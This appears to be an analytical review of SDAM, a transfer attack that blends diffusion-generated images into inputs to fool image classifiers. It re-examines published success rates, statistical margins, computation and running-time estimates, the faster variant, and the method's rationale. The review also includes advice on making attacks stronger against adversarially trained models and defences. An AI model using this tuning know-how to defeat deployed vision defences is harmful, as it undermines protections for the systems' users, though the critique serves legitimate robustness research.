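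SDAM's blending hardly changed success on the surrogate, the model the attacker already holds. Across the four surrogates, SDAM scored between 97.6% and 99.7%, at most 0.6 points (six images) below PAM.

The other three surrogates show the same pattern, though the size of the lead varies. The next table shows the average rates for the three ordinary victim models and for the three adversarially trained ones. The leads are computed before rounding.

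| Surrogate | PAM, ordinary | SDAM, ordinary | Lead | PAM, adv. trained | SDAM, adv. trained | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 77.0 | 92.6 | 15.6 | 38.8 | 63.5 | 24.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 80.9 | 93.5 | 12.6 | 47.6 | 74.3 | 26.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 88.0 | 94.9 | 6.9 | 64.2 | 81.2 | 17.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.5 | 91.3 | 14.7 | 46.2 | 71.2 | 25.0 |

SDAM's averages on ordinary victims are all between 91% and 95%, while PAM's range from 77% to 88%, so SDAM's lead on those victims varies mostly because PAM's results do. PAM lost to another baseline only once, when Admix scored 75.6% to PAM's 75.3% on transfer from ResNet-101 to Inception-v4.

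The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. PAM, which uses no generated images, fooled IncRes-v2ens 26.2% of the time with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 56.8% of the time with Inception-ResNet-v2, which has the same architecture as the victim. That gain of 30.6 points put PAM ten points above SDAM with Inception-v3. However, an attacker seldom knows the victim's architecture, and SDAM reached 76.4% with Inception-ResNet-v2.

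### Why the lead looks largest on the harder victims

Liu and colleagues conclude that generated images help "especially for adversarially trained models". This is true in percentage points, where the average lead over PAM is 12.5 on ordinary victim models and 23.4 on adversarially trained ones.

Some of that difference arises because SDAM has less room to improve when PAM's success rate is already high. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source model, PAM fooled Inception-v3 on 91.4% of the images, so SDAM could gain at most 8.6 points, and it gained 4.7. A somewhat stronger attack also gains mainly on images where the weaker one narrowly failed, and there are usually more of these when the weaker attack succeeds about half the time than when it nearly always succeeds. SDAM's largest lead, 28.3 points, came where PAM's success rate was 54.1%.

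Odds, the number of successes per failure, make the comparison fairer. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, PAM fooled ResNet-101 on 734 images and failed on 266, for odds of about 2.8. SDAM fooled it on 909 and failed on 91, for odds of 10, which is 3.6 times as high. On IncRes-v2ens, the odds rose from 0.36 to 0.88, a factor of 2.5. SDAM's lead on IncRes-v2ens, the harder model to fool, is larger in percentage points but smaller in odds.

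Across all 24 pairs, SDAM multiplied PAM's odds of success by between 2.3 and 4.0, averaging 3.2 for ordinary victim models and 2.9 for adversarially trained ones. By this measure, SDAM has no special advantage against adversarial training. Because the factor is broadly similar everywhere, SDAM gains more percentage points where PAM succeeded less often.

Ratios of success rates distort the comparison in the other direction. SDAM's rate is 1.8 times PAM's on IncRes-v2ens and 1.2 times PAM's on ResNet-101, mostly because PAM's rate on IncRes-v2ens is so low. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a paper on attacks that aim for one chosen wrong label, suggests that improvements are generally larger when the baseline is weaker. Its method for fine-tuning adversarial examples raised one attack's success rate by about ten percent on a model that was easy to attack and almost doubled it on a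 harder one.

### What 1,000 images can settle

Suppose two attacks have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on separate random samples of *n* images. The usual 95% margin for the difference is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For attacks built on Inception-v3 and tested on IncRes-v2ens, SDAM leads PAM by 20.6 points, with a margin of error of 4.1. The smallest of the 24 leads is 4.7 points, with a margin of error of 2.1. Chance in the selection of images is therefore unlikely to explain any of the leads.

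The formula probably gives too wide a margin here, because both attacks started from the same images. Some images are easier to attack than others, so the two attacks tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, and the difference between their success rates varies less than it would with separate sets of images. Calculating the exact margin would require the number of images on which only one attack succeeded, but the paper reports only totals.

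All 24 comparisons use the same 1,000 images from the contest set, so they are not independent. If those images happened to suit SDAM, its measured gain would be higher in every comparison. The paper also reports only one rate for each pair and doesn't show how much it varies over repeated runs, although SDAM draws new random images each time.

### Attacking four models at once

An attacker who has several surrogates can attack them together. Liu and colleagues averaged the logits of all four ordinary networks, meaning the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class before turning them into probabilities:

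$$l(x)=\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}l_k(x).$$

The attack treats *l*(*x*) as the output of a single model when computing its loss. Only the three adversarially trained networks remain as unseen victim models.

SDAM fooled them on 95.2%, 94.4% and 89.0% of the images, against 89.0%, 86.4% and 75.6% for PAM. Its leads of 6.2, 8.0 and 13.4 points are smaller than the 26.7, 26.8 and 20.6 points with Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, because PAM had become much better. SDAM's odds of success were 2.5, 2.7 and 2.6 times PAM's, within the range for single surrogates.

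Adding surrogates improves every attack, and the gain is large compared with SDAM's. On IncRes-v2ens, plain SIM rose from 19.7% with Inception-v3 alone to 70.6% with all four networks, while SDAM reached 46.8% with Inception-v3 alone. An attacker who has only that surrogate would therefore do better to look for more models before generating images. Combining the two helps further, as SDAM reached 89.0% with all four networks.

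Admix did not improve on SIM in this setting. The two have identical rates on Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, and Admix is one point lower on IncRes-v2ens. Mixing in a second picture does not guarantee better transfer when the gradient averages over several networks.

### Seven further defences

Liu and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 against seven defences. Most of the defences alter the image before classifying it, so the perturbation has to still work after the alteration.

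| Defence | How it works | SIM | PAM | SDAM | SDAM minus PAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HGD | removes noise with a network trained to restore a classifier's internal features | 15.7 | 25.5 | 45.7 | 20.2 |
| R&P | resizes and pads the image at random | 19.1 | 24.4 | 47.8 | 23.4 |
| NIPS-r3 | third-ranked defence of the NIPS 2017 contest | 25.8 | 33.1 | 60.6 | 27.5 |
| ComDefend | compresses and rebuilds the image with neural networks | 46.2 | 56.4 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
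| Bit-Red | reduces the number of brightness levels | 14.9 | 24.8 | 45.0 | 20.2 |
| RS (randomised smoothing) | classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote | 26.3 | 29.9 | 41.3 | 11.4 |
| NRP | cleans the image with an adversarially trained purifier | 12.3 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| Average | | 22.9 | 29.8 | 47.9 | 18.1 |

Five of the seven leads are above 20 points. The exceptions are RS and NRP.

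Many of RS's failures probably have little to do with the attack. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that even I-FGSM, which hardly transfers, had a success rate of 26.2% on a model defended by RS, against 5.9% on one defended by HGD. Voting over noisy copies lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and those errors count towards every attack's success rate. If RS misclassified, say, 25% of the untouched images, then PAM would have added about 5 points and SDAM about 16. Percentage points suit this comparison because subtracting one attack's rate from the other's removes the shared errors, while a ratio of the two rates would hide most of the gain.

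NRP is different because every attack did badly against it. PAM's rate was the lowest in its column, which left plenty of room for improvement, but SDAM fooled only 34 more images out of 1,000. The margin of error for two separate samples would be 3.2 points, so this 3.4-point lead is barely larger than chance could produce. The lead would be much more convincing if SDAM had fooled nearly all the images that PAM did and 34 others, but we can't tell from the published totals.

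The low rates on NRP also depend on the test. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, PAM examples made on ResNet-50 succeeded against NRP 69.0% of the time, compared with 14.6% for PAM in the test by Liu and colleagues. The two tests use different surrogates and image sizes. The classifier behind the purifier may also differ, but Liu and colleagues do not name theirs. They also do not discuss why their gain on NRP is so small.

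PAM's developers had earlier tested it against five of these defences, also from Inception-v3, and reported much higher success rates on four of them than Liu and colleagues did. For example, they reported 41.0% on HGD, where Liu and colleagues found 25.5%, and 40.3% on R&P, compared with 24.4%. On RS their rate was lower, at 24.3% compared with 29.9%. Over the five defences, PAM averages 43.5% in its developers' tests and 33.9% in the later ones, while SDAM averages 54.4%. SDAM's lead therefore shrinks from 20.6 points to 10.9 with the developers' figures. The two studies used different images, so the smaller lead is no more exact than the larger. But their results for PAM on ordinary victims agree to within about four points, so the results on defences are the less dependable part of the evidence.

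### No independent rerun

No other paper appears to have rerun SDAM. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers 19 input transformation attacks, including all five baselines, but not SDAM. Anyone rerunning it would have to guess the unreported generator settings and decide whether to round the finished pixels to whole numbers. Steps of 1.6 leave most pixel values fractional. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, which rounds the pixels, because several studies skip this.

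Rerunning attacks under equal conditions has changed published rankings before. AI-FGTM, a 2022 attack that replaces the sign function in the update with a smoother one, had an average success rate of 36.3% over the benchmark's 13 models. Two older attacks did better, with MI-FGSM averaging 38.3% and variance tuning 52.7%.

PAM beat Admix in 23 of the 24 pairs tested by Liu and colleagues, but in the benchmark PAM averaged 55.8% and Admix 56.6%. That difference means little, but PAM's clear advantage had disappeared. The benchmark uses a different surrogate, and its victims include four vision transformers, on all of which Admix did better. SDAM's lead over PAM is several times larger than PAM's lead over Admix was, so it would have to shrink more before the order changed. SDAM's lead has not been tested on vision transformers.

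## How does the fast variant cut the computation, and what does it give up?

SDAM-Fast makes its 20 pictures once, from the clean image, and blends the same 20 into every iteration. Liu and colleagues proposed it because generating new pictures each time takes so much computation. The averaged gradient becomes

$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_{x_t}J\Big(\frac{1}{2^i}\big(\eta\,x_t+(1-\eta)\,x_0^{j}\big),\;y\Big).$$

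The fast variant's equation is the same as SDAM's, except that it uses $x_0^{j}$, a picture generated from the starting image, instead of $x_t^{j}$, which is generated from the current one. The blends still change at every step because the attacked image does, but the generated part of each blend stays fixed.

*Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022), a study of training classifiers on generated images, reports that its pictures were also made in advance and stored, because Stable Diffusion was too slow to run during training. SDAM-Fast needs little storage. Twenty uncompressed pictures of 299 by 299 pixels per attacked image take up about 5.4 MB, or 5.4 GB for 1,000 attacked images.

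### What reusing the pictures changes

With the same random noise, SDAM and SDAM-Fast have identical first iterations. They differ from the second iteration, when SDAM makes new pictures from an image whose pixel values have changed by 1.6. SDAM's tenth and last batch starts from an image whose pixel values have changed by at most 14.4.

SDAM's later pictures therefore differ from the first batch in both the starting image, which is slightly altered, and the noise, which is drawn afresh. At a strength of 0.7, the fresh noise probably changes the pictures more than the perturbation does. If so, SDAM-Fast mainly gives up variety, since it uses 20 different pictures over the whole attack and SDAM uses 200.

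Using varied pictures could help by averaging out random errors in the gradient. In a simple model, each generated picture adds an independent error with variance σ², so averaging over 20 pictures reduces the variance to σ²/20. In SDAM-Fast, the next nine iterations repeat roughly the same errors, so accumulating gradients does not reduce the variance further. In SDAM, each iteration brings new errors, and the average over all ten has a variance of σ²/200. SDAM's typical error is smaller than SDAM-Fast's by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The actual difference should be smaller because the real errors also depend on the attacked image, which changes between iterations.

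### Counting pictures and gradient evaluations

Let $c_{\text{gen}}$ be the time to generate one picture and $c_{\text{grad}}$ the time for one gradient evaluation. For *T* iterations, *n* pictures per batch and *m* scale copies, attacking one image takes

$$C_{\text{SDAM}}=Tn\,c_{\text{gen}}+Tnm\,c_{\text{grad}},\qquad C_{\text{Fast}}=n\,c_{\text{gen}}+Tnm\,c_{\text{grad}}.$$

With *T* = 10, *n* = 20 and *m* = 5, SDAM generates 200 images, while SDAM-Fast generates 20. Both compute 1,000 gradients, so the fast variant reduces only the computation spent on generating images.

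How much faster it runs depends on the ratio ρ = $c_{\text{grad}}/c_{\text{gen}}$:

$$\frac{C_{\text{SDAM}}}{C_{\text{Fast}}}=\frac{T+Tm\rho}{1+Tm\rho}=\frac{10+50\rho}{1+50\rho}.$$

If computing gradients took no time, SDAM-Fast would be ten times as fast as SDAM. If generating a picture took as long as 50 gradient evaluations, SDAM-Fast would be 5.5 times as fast. The number of pictures per batch cancels out of this ratio, so generating fewer speeds up both attacks by the same factor.

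The other attacks need far fewer gradients and no generated pictures:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per iteration | Gradient evaluations per image | Generated pictures per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIM | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| TIM | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| SIM | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Admix | 15 | 150 | 0 |
| PAM | 32 | 320 | 0 |
| SDAM-Fast | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| SDAM | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |

For the 1,000 contest images, SDAM and SDAM-Fast both require a million gradient evaluations per surrogate, but SDAM-Fast reduces the number of generated images from 200,000 to 20,000.

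The first copy on each of PAM's eight paths is the attacked image itself, so computing its gradient only once would reduce the evaluations from 32 to 25.

To match PAM's computation, Zhang and colleagues gave SIM 32 scale copies and Admix eight. Admix usually adds three pictures, which would make 24 inputs with eight copies, so it reaches 32 only if they used four pictures. Liu and colleagues left every baseline at its default settings.

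In *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) argue that the more a transformation changes an image, the less stable the gradient becomes, so an attack has to average over more copies. But extra copies can also help when the transformation stays the same. In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the number of copies from 10 to 101 for several attacks, and success rates generally rose with it.

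With SDAM-Fast, an attacker can also reuse pictures across surrogates, which reduces the computation further than the formula shows. The pictures depend only on the clean image, the prompt and the random noise, so the same 20 per image work with any surrogate. Testing all four surrogates on the contest images takes 20,000 pictures if the attacker keeps them, and 80,000 otherwise. SDAM needs 800,000 either way, because each surrogate changes the attacked image differently and the later pictures start from that image. An SDAM-Fast attacker can also reuse the stored pictures after changing the mixing ratio or the number of scale copies, and needs new ones only after changing the strength, prompt or generator settings.

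### From pictures to denoising steps

As an illustration, take the common default of 50 denoising steps, or 35 per picture at SDAM's strength of 0.7. Attacking one image then takes

$$200\times35=7{,}000\ \text{steps for SDAM},\qquad 20\times35=700\ \text{steps for SDAM-Fast}.$$

Prompt guidance usually runs the denoising network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and pushes the result toward the prompted version. At that rate, SDAM needs 14,000 network evaluations per attacked image and SDAM-Fast needs 1,400. A 25-step schedule would halve these numbers without changing the number of gradients through the surrogate.

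### Estimated running times

Liu and colleagues give no running times, but other sources report times for both parts of the work on specific graphics cards. Hugging Face's documentation page *PyTorch 2.0* lists how many denoising steps per second Stable Diffusion completes in image-to-image generation at 512 by 512 pixels. The table uses the page's figures for an uncompiled model processing batches of 16 pictures and applies them to 35 steps per picture.

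| Graphics card | Seconds per picture | 200 pictures (SDAM) | 20 pictures (SDAM-Fast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T4 | 5.1 | 17 minutes | 103 seconds |
| V100 | 1.3 | 4.4 minutes | 27 seconds |
| RTX 3090 | 1.3 | 4.3 minutes | 26 seconds |
| A100 | 0.7 | 2.4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| RTX 4090 | 0.7 | 2.3 minutes | 14 seconds |

Increasing the batch size from 1 to 16 images raises total speed by only about 20% on the RTX 3090, from 22 to 27 steps per second, and only slightly more than doubles it on the A100.

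A second set of measurements on the RTX 3090, from *Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model* (2024), gives a somewhat higher figure. With a 25-step schedule, one card produced 20,502 images per hour at a strength of 0.1, or one every 0.18 seconds, and 2,957 per hour at full strength, or one every 1.22 seconds. The roughly 22.5 extra steps at full strength took 1.04 seconds, or about 0.046 seconds each, so 35 steps would take about 1.7 seconds including the fixed overhead.

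Timings of ordinary text-to-image generation suggest the same range. *StableRep* (2023) reports that generating an image in 50 steps takes about 0.8 seconds on an A100 and 2.3 seconds on a V100, and *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) reports 1.0 second on an A6000. Seventy percent of these times is about 0.6, 1.6 and 0.7 seconds, respectively.

The surrogate is much faster. In *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020) timed attacks on 1,000 images with a GTX 1080 Ti, an older card. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, an attack that computed ten gradients per image took 174.5 seconds. Adding SIM's five scale copies raised this to 50 gradients per image and 608.2 seconds. The 40,000 additional gradients took 433.7 seconds, or about 10.8 milliseconds each.

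On the RTX 3090 they should take less time. *NVIDIA RTX 3090 Benchmarks for TensorFlow*, by the computer vendor Exxact, measured 698 images per second when training Inception-v3, or 1.4 milliseconds per image. An attack could be faster because it can skip the weight gradients that training computes, but it might well be slower because Exxact used large batches and does not state the numerical precision. A range of 1.4 to 10.8 milliseconds should cover most implementations.

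Combining 1.3 to 1.7 seconds per picture with this range gives a rough estimate for one attacked image on an RTX 3090, in seconds:

| Attack | Generating pictures | Computing gradients | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAM | 0 | 0.5–3.5 | 0.5–3.5 |
| SDAM-Fast | 26–34 | 1.4–11 | 27–45 |
| SDAM | 260–340 | 1.4–11 | 261–351 |

SDAM-Fast would therefore run about seven to ten times as fast as SDAM. For 1,000 images and one surrogate, SDAM would take three to four days on the card, SDAM-Fast eight to twelve hours, and PAM at most an hour.

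Image generation still takes 70% to 96% of SDAM-Fast's running time. Generating one image takes as long as 120 to 1,200 gradient evaluations, but SDAM-Fast uses each image for only 50 evaluations (five scale copies in each of ten iterations), and SDAM for only five. A faster generator would speed up both attacks and narrow the gap between their running times.

The speed-up could be smaller with smaller images or several surrogates. The timings are for images of 512 by 512 pixels, but Stable Diffusion's own script would turn a contest image into one of 288 by 288, which has less than a third as many pixels. If generation time fell in proportion, SDAM-Fast would be about five to nine times as fast as SDAM. With several surrogates, each gradient evaluation runs through all of them. In timings by Zou and colleagues, adding gradients for the same four networks that Liu and colleagues combined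 took about six times as long as using Inception-v3 alone. At that rate, 1,000 evaluations would take 67 seconds, and the speed-up could drop to 3.5.

### How much of the gain survives

SDAM-Fast beat PAM on all 24 pairs of a surrogate and an unseen victim, by 4.6 to 21.1 percentage points. These are its success rates in percent, with the surrogates' own results in brackets:

| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
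| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | (98.0) | 90.2 | 90.0 | 86.6 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 37.0 |
| Inception-v4 | 93.8 | (98.3) | 91.0 | 89.7 | 75.2 | 70.9 | 54.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 96.0 | 95.1 | (99.6) | 92.9 | 83.0 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.1 | 88.2 | 88.4 | (97.9) | 72.2 | 66.6 | 50.0 |

To see how much of SDAM's advantage this preserves, divide SDAM-Fast's gain over PAM by SDAM's:

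$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{Fast}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{PAM}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{SDAM}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{PAM}}}.$$

With Inception-v3 as surrogate, PAM averaged 77.0% on the three ordinary victims, SDAM-Fast 88.9% and SDAM 92.6%. SDAM-Fast therefore gained 12.0 of SDAM's 15.6 points, or 77%. On the three adversarially trained victims it gained 13.9 of 24.7 points, or 56%. The same calculation for every surrogate gives:

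| Surrogate | SDAM-Fast, ordinary | SDAM, ordinary | Share kept | SDAM-Fast, adv. trained | SDAM, adv. trained | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 88.9 | 92.6 | 77% | 52.7 | 63.5 | 56% |
| Inception-v4 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 84% | 66.8 | 74.3 | 72% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 96% | 76.0 | 81.2 | 69% |
| ResNet-101 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 84% | 62.9 | 71.2 | 67% |

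Inception-v3 is the least favourable surrogate for the fast variant. With ResNet-101, the fast variant kept 84% of the gain on ordinary victims and 67% on adversarially trained ones. Across all four surrogates, reusing the pictures lowered the success rate on average by 2.1 points on ordinary victims and 8.0 on adversarially trained ones. The largest loss was 12.1 points, for attacks made on Inception-v3 and transferred to Inc-v3ens3.

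With Inception-ResNet-v2, the fast variant lost one, one and six images out of 1,000 on ordinary victims. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the ten batches of pictures had no measurable benefit there.

Success rates can't exceed 100%, which explains part of the contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained victims, as it did for SDAM's lead over PAM. Comparing odds reduces the contrast. On average, SDAM's odds of success were 1.3 times SDAM-Fast's on ordinary victims and 1.5 times on adversarially trained ones. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, the two ratios were almost equal, at 1.55 and 1.61, even though the shares kept were 77% and 56%. New pictures may help somewhat more against adversarially trained models, but the difference is much smaller than it appears in percentage points.

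When Liu and colleagues used all four ordinary networks together as surrogates, SDAM-Fast fooled the three adversarially trained victims on 94.3%, 92.9% and 85.9% of the images. These rates were 0.9, 1.5 and 3.1 points lower than SDAM's, and SDAM-Fast kept 80% of SDAM's gain over PAM. An attacker with several surrogates therefore has less reason to generate new pictures at every step.

SDAM-Fast did worst against the seven further defences, where it averaged 39.1% and kept about half of SDAM's 18-point lead. One of those results looks odd because SDAM-Fast has exactly the same rate, 38.2%, on R&P and NIPS-r3, while the other attacks all did better on NIPS-r3 by 6.7 to 12.8 points. This may be a copying error, although the reported average is consistent with the figure. Excluding NIPS-r3, SDAM-Fast kept 61% of the lead.

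### Adding DIM, TIM or PAM

Attackers can combine input transformations, for example by resizing each blended copy as DIM does. Liu and colleagues tested such combinations only with SDAM-Fast, citing the computation SDAM would need. They used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and added DIM, TIM or both to each attack. The table shows average success rates on the three ordinary and three adversarially trained victim models.

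| Added transformation | PAM, ordinary | SDAM-Fast, ordinary | PAM, adv. trained | SDAM-Fast, adv. trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.0 | 88.9 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| DIM | 88.4 | 91.6 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
| TIM | 77.3 | 88.6 | 56.9 | 71.8 |
| DIM and TIM | 87.5 | 90.5 | 72.6 | 81.3 |

DIM and TIM need no extra gradient evaluations. DIM resizes and pads inputs that the surrogate would process anyway, and TIM blurs the averaged gradient once per iteration. On adversarially trained victims, adding TIM raised SDAM-Fast's average by 19.0 points, and adding both raised it by 28.6. Switching from SDAM-Fast to SDAM raised the average by only 10.8 points and, by the estimates above, would take about four to five more minutes per image.

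The 180 additional pictures are therefore a poor first addition to an attack on adversarially trained victims. Without any generated pictures, even PAM with DIM and TIM reached 72.6% on those victims, compared with 63.5% for SDAM alone. SDAM was still ahead on ordinary victims, at 92.6% to 87.5%. It might gain as much from DIM and TIM as SDAM-Fast did, but there are no results for that combination.

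DIM also reduced the advantage of generated pictures on ordinary models, cutting SDAM-Fast's lead over PAM from 12.0 points to 3.1. The 100% ceiling on success rates explains only part of this, since SDAM-Fast's odds of success, calculated from these averages, also fell relative to PAM's, from 2.4 times as high to 1.4 times. Resizing the image and blending in pictures therefore seem to have partly the same effect on ordinary models. On adversarially trained models, SDAM-Fast's odds stayed between 1.6 and 1.9 times PAM's in every row of the table.

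Combining SDAM-Fast with PAM instead adds another path from each blend toward a flat colour. Liu and colleagues again limited the computation, using only one of PAM's eight paths. The average rose from 88.9% to 89.8% on ordinary victim models and from 52.7% to 58.5% on adversarially trained ones.

The paper does not report how many gradients this took. If all 20 blends follow both paths with five copies each, an iteration needs 200 gradient evaluations, or 180 if the attack computes the shared first copy only once per blend. Eight paths would need 800. The attack would still generate 20 pictures, but at the slower gradient speed the surrogate's gradients would take 86 seconds per image, well above the time for making the pictures.

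### Making new pictures every few iterations

SDAM and SDAM-Fast are the two ends of a range. An attack could also make a new batch every *k* iterations and reuse it in between, which would take

$$P(k)=n\left\lceil\frac{T}{k}\right\rceil$$

pictures per attacked image. The brackets mean rounding up. SDAM is the case *k* = 1 and SDAM-Fast the case *k* = 10. Liu and colleagues did not test any value in between. The times below use the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for the RTX 3090.

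| New pictures every | Batches | Pictures per image | Estimated seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 iteration (SDAM) | 10 | 200 | 261–351 |
| 2 iterations | 5 | 100 | 131–181 |
| 5 iterations | 2 | 40 | 53–79 |
| 10 iterations (SDAM-Fast) | 1 | 20 | 27–45 |

Values of *k* that do not divide ten evenly are wasteful. With *k* = 3, for example, the attack would make a fourth batch and use it only in the last iteration.

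The simple error model suggests that the first few additional batches would help most. If errors from different pictures are independent, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pictures. Going from 20 pictures to 40 would reduce it by 29%, and going from 20 to 200 would reduce it by 68%. One additional batch would therefore bring over two fifths of the possible reduction with a ninth of the additional pictures. Five batches in total, or 100 pictures, would bring about four fifths of it with less than half of the additional pictures. A less noisy gradient does not raise success rates in proportion, so how much they would improve is an open question.

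This reasoning assumes that SDAM benefits from having more pictures, and not from basing them on the current image. An experiment could test this by generating 200 pictures from the clean image at the start and using a different 20 in each iteration. If this matched SDAM, the current image would not matter, and an attacker could make all the pictures in advance and reuse them for every surrogate, which SDAM does not allow. If it only matched SDAM-Fast, the benefit would have to come from basing the pictures on the current image, and regenerating them every few iterations would be the more promising compromise.

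Batch size is another setting to test. Liu and colleagues chose a batch of 20 pictures based on tests of SDAM-Fast, whose success rates kept rising with larger batches. SDAM generates new pictures at each iteration, so it may need fewer per batch. With two pictures per iteration, it would generate 20 in total, as many as SDAM-Fast, and compute 100 gradients per attacked image instead of 1,000.

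## Is it the synthetic images that help, or something else in the method?

SDAM-Fast transfers far better than Admix, but the two attacks differ in more than the source of the images they blend in. SDAM-Fast blends in images of the same class as the input, and these make up 40% of the blend, while Admix's photographs make up about 17%. SDAM-Fast also uses 20 images where Admix uses three, and it keeps the same ones in every iteration. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the images being synthetic, but they changed all of these things together in their experiments.

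### The argument from classifier training

Liu and colleagues based their idea on two earlier papers. Lin and colleagues had drawn an analogy between making an adversarial example and training a network. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, had found that classifiers trained on a mix of photographs and Stable Diffusion pictures cope better with some unfamiliar kinds of images. Liu and colleagues add that earlier input transformations "mainly utilize real data", which they think may limit transfer.

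Bansal and Grover generated 1.3 million pictures, as many as there are training photographs in ImageNet, from 80 prompt templates filled in with the class names. They trained five types of classifier on the photographs, on the generated pictures, and on both. Besides ordinary ImageNet photographs, the tests included sketches, artistic renditions such as paintings, and two further collections of photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. For one of the classifiers, ResNeXt-50, the accuracies in percent were:

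| Training images | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 78.4 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 68.5 | 40.6 |
| Generated pictures | 32.4 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 19.4 |
| Both | 78.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 39.4 |

Adding generated pictures raised accuracy by about 15 points on sketches and 14 on renditions, but did not raise it on photographs. The prompts explain part of this, because some of the 80 templates were for sketches or renditions. In a smaller test with 100 classes, pictures from all 80 templates raised accuracy on sketches from 28.6% to 48.4%. Pictures from the single template "a photo of a [class]", which is also SDAM's prompt, raised it only to 35.7%. Pictures generated from a real photograph and its label, as in SDAM, raised it to 46.7%.

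The combined training set also had twice as many images as the set of photographs. For comparison, Bansal and Grover added the same number of images made with DeepAugment, which distorts existing photographs. Average accuracy over the five test sets rose from 56.2% to 64.1% with DeepAugment and to 66.0% with Stable Diffusion, so the distorted photographs gave about four fifths as much gain as the Stable Diffusion images.

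Liu and colleagues summarise Bansal and Grover's study as showing that generalisation suffers if either the real or the generated data is missing, but the study's results depend on the measure. Bansal and Grover also measured effective robustness, which is how much better a classifier does on unfamiliar images than its accuracy on ordinary ones would suggest. Leaving out the generated images lowered average effective robustness from 8.6 points to zero, the level of standard training, without affecting accuracy on ordinary photographs. Leaving out the photographs cut accuracy severely but raised effective robustness to 35.6 points.

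### Do generated training images beat photographs?

Later studies compared the two sources more directly, and photographs usually worked better. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether images generated by Stable Diffusion are more useful than photographs from its training data, LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. They searched LAION-2B for images matching the classes of five recognition tasks, generated images for the same classes, and fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on each set.

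In tests by Geng and colleagues, generated pictures never beat an equal number of retrieved photographs. The gap was largest for recognising aircraft types, where 139,000 generated pictures raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% and the same number of photographs raised it to 82.7%. Matching 15,000 photographs took 500,000 generated pictures. Adding generated pictures to the full set of aircraft photographs lowered accuracy.

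They also altered the retrieved photographs by image-to-image generation, the procedure SDAM uses, and trained on the results. On aircraft, any amount of added noise lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, the noise had little effect until the strength reached about 0.5. At strengths of 0.6 and above, which include SDAM's 0.7, the alteration could damage details that distinguish similar classes, such as the number of engines on an aircraft. Even so, aircraft photographs altered this heavily were better training data than pictures generated from text alone, perhaps because they kept the original composition.

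Images from newer generators can be less useful for training classifiers. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers entirely on images from 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025. With class names as prompts, accuracy on real photographs tended to fall as the generators became newer, although the images looked better and followed the prompts more closely. The newer generators produced a narrower range of images with less realistic fine texture. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) also notes that using synthetic images indiscriminately can worsen generalisation because of artifacts and differences from real data.

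Stable Diffusion's autoencoder does some of the damage before any noise is added. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through it and trained classifiers on the output. Accuracy dropped only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for classifiers that used just the fine detail in the images, it dropped from 51.6% to 37.6%. Every picture that SDAM blends in has gone through such an autoencoder.

These results give no reason to expect generated images to work better than photographs in attacks. They do not rule out a benefit, however, since a poor training image could still be a useful overlay.

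### Where the analogy is loose

In Lin and colleagues' analogy, the surrogate takes the place of the training data and the adversarial example takes the place of the weights. A generated picture is therefore not the counterpart of a training image. It is part of an alteration

$$T_j(x)=\eta\,x+(1-\eta)\,x^{j},$$

which turns the surrogate *f* into a slightly different classifier, $f(T_j(x))$. Twenty pictures give 20 such classifiers, and the attack tries to fool all of them.

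Lin and colleagues require the alteration to leave the loss roughly unchanged, and they checked this for changes in brightness. Liu and colleagues report no such check for their blends. Blending in a picture of the same class is more likely to keep the loss roughly unchanged than blending in a picture of something else, so the analogy gives a reason to match the class, but not to prefer synthetic pictures to photographs.

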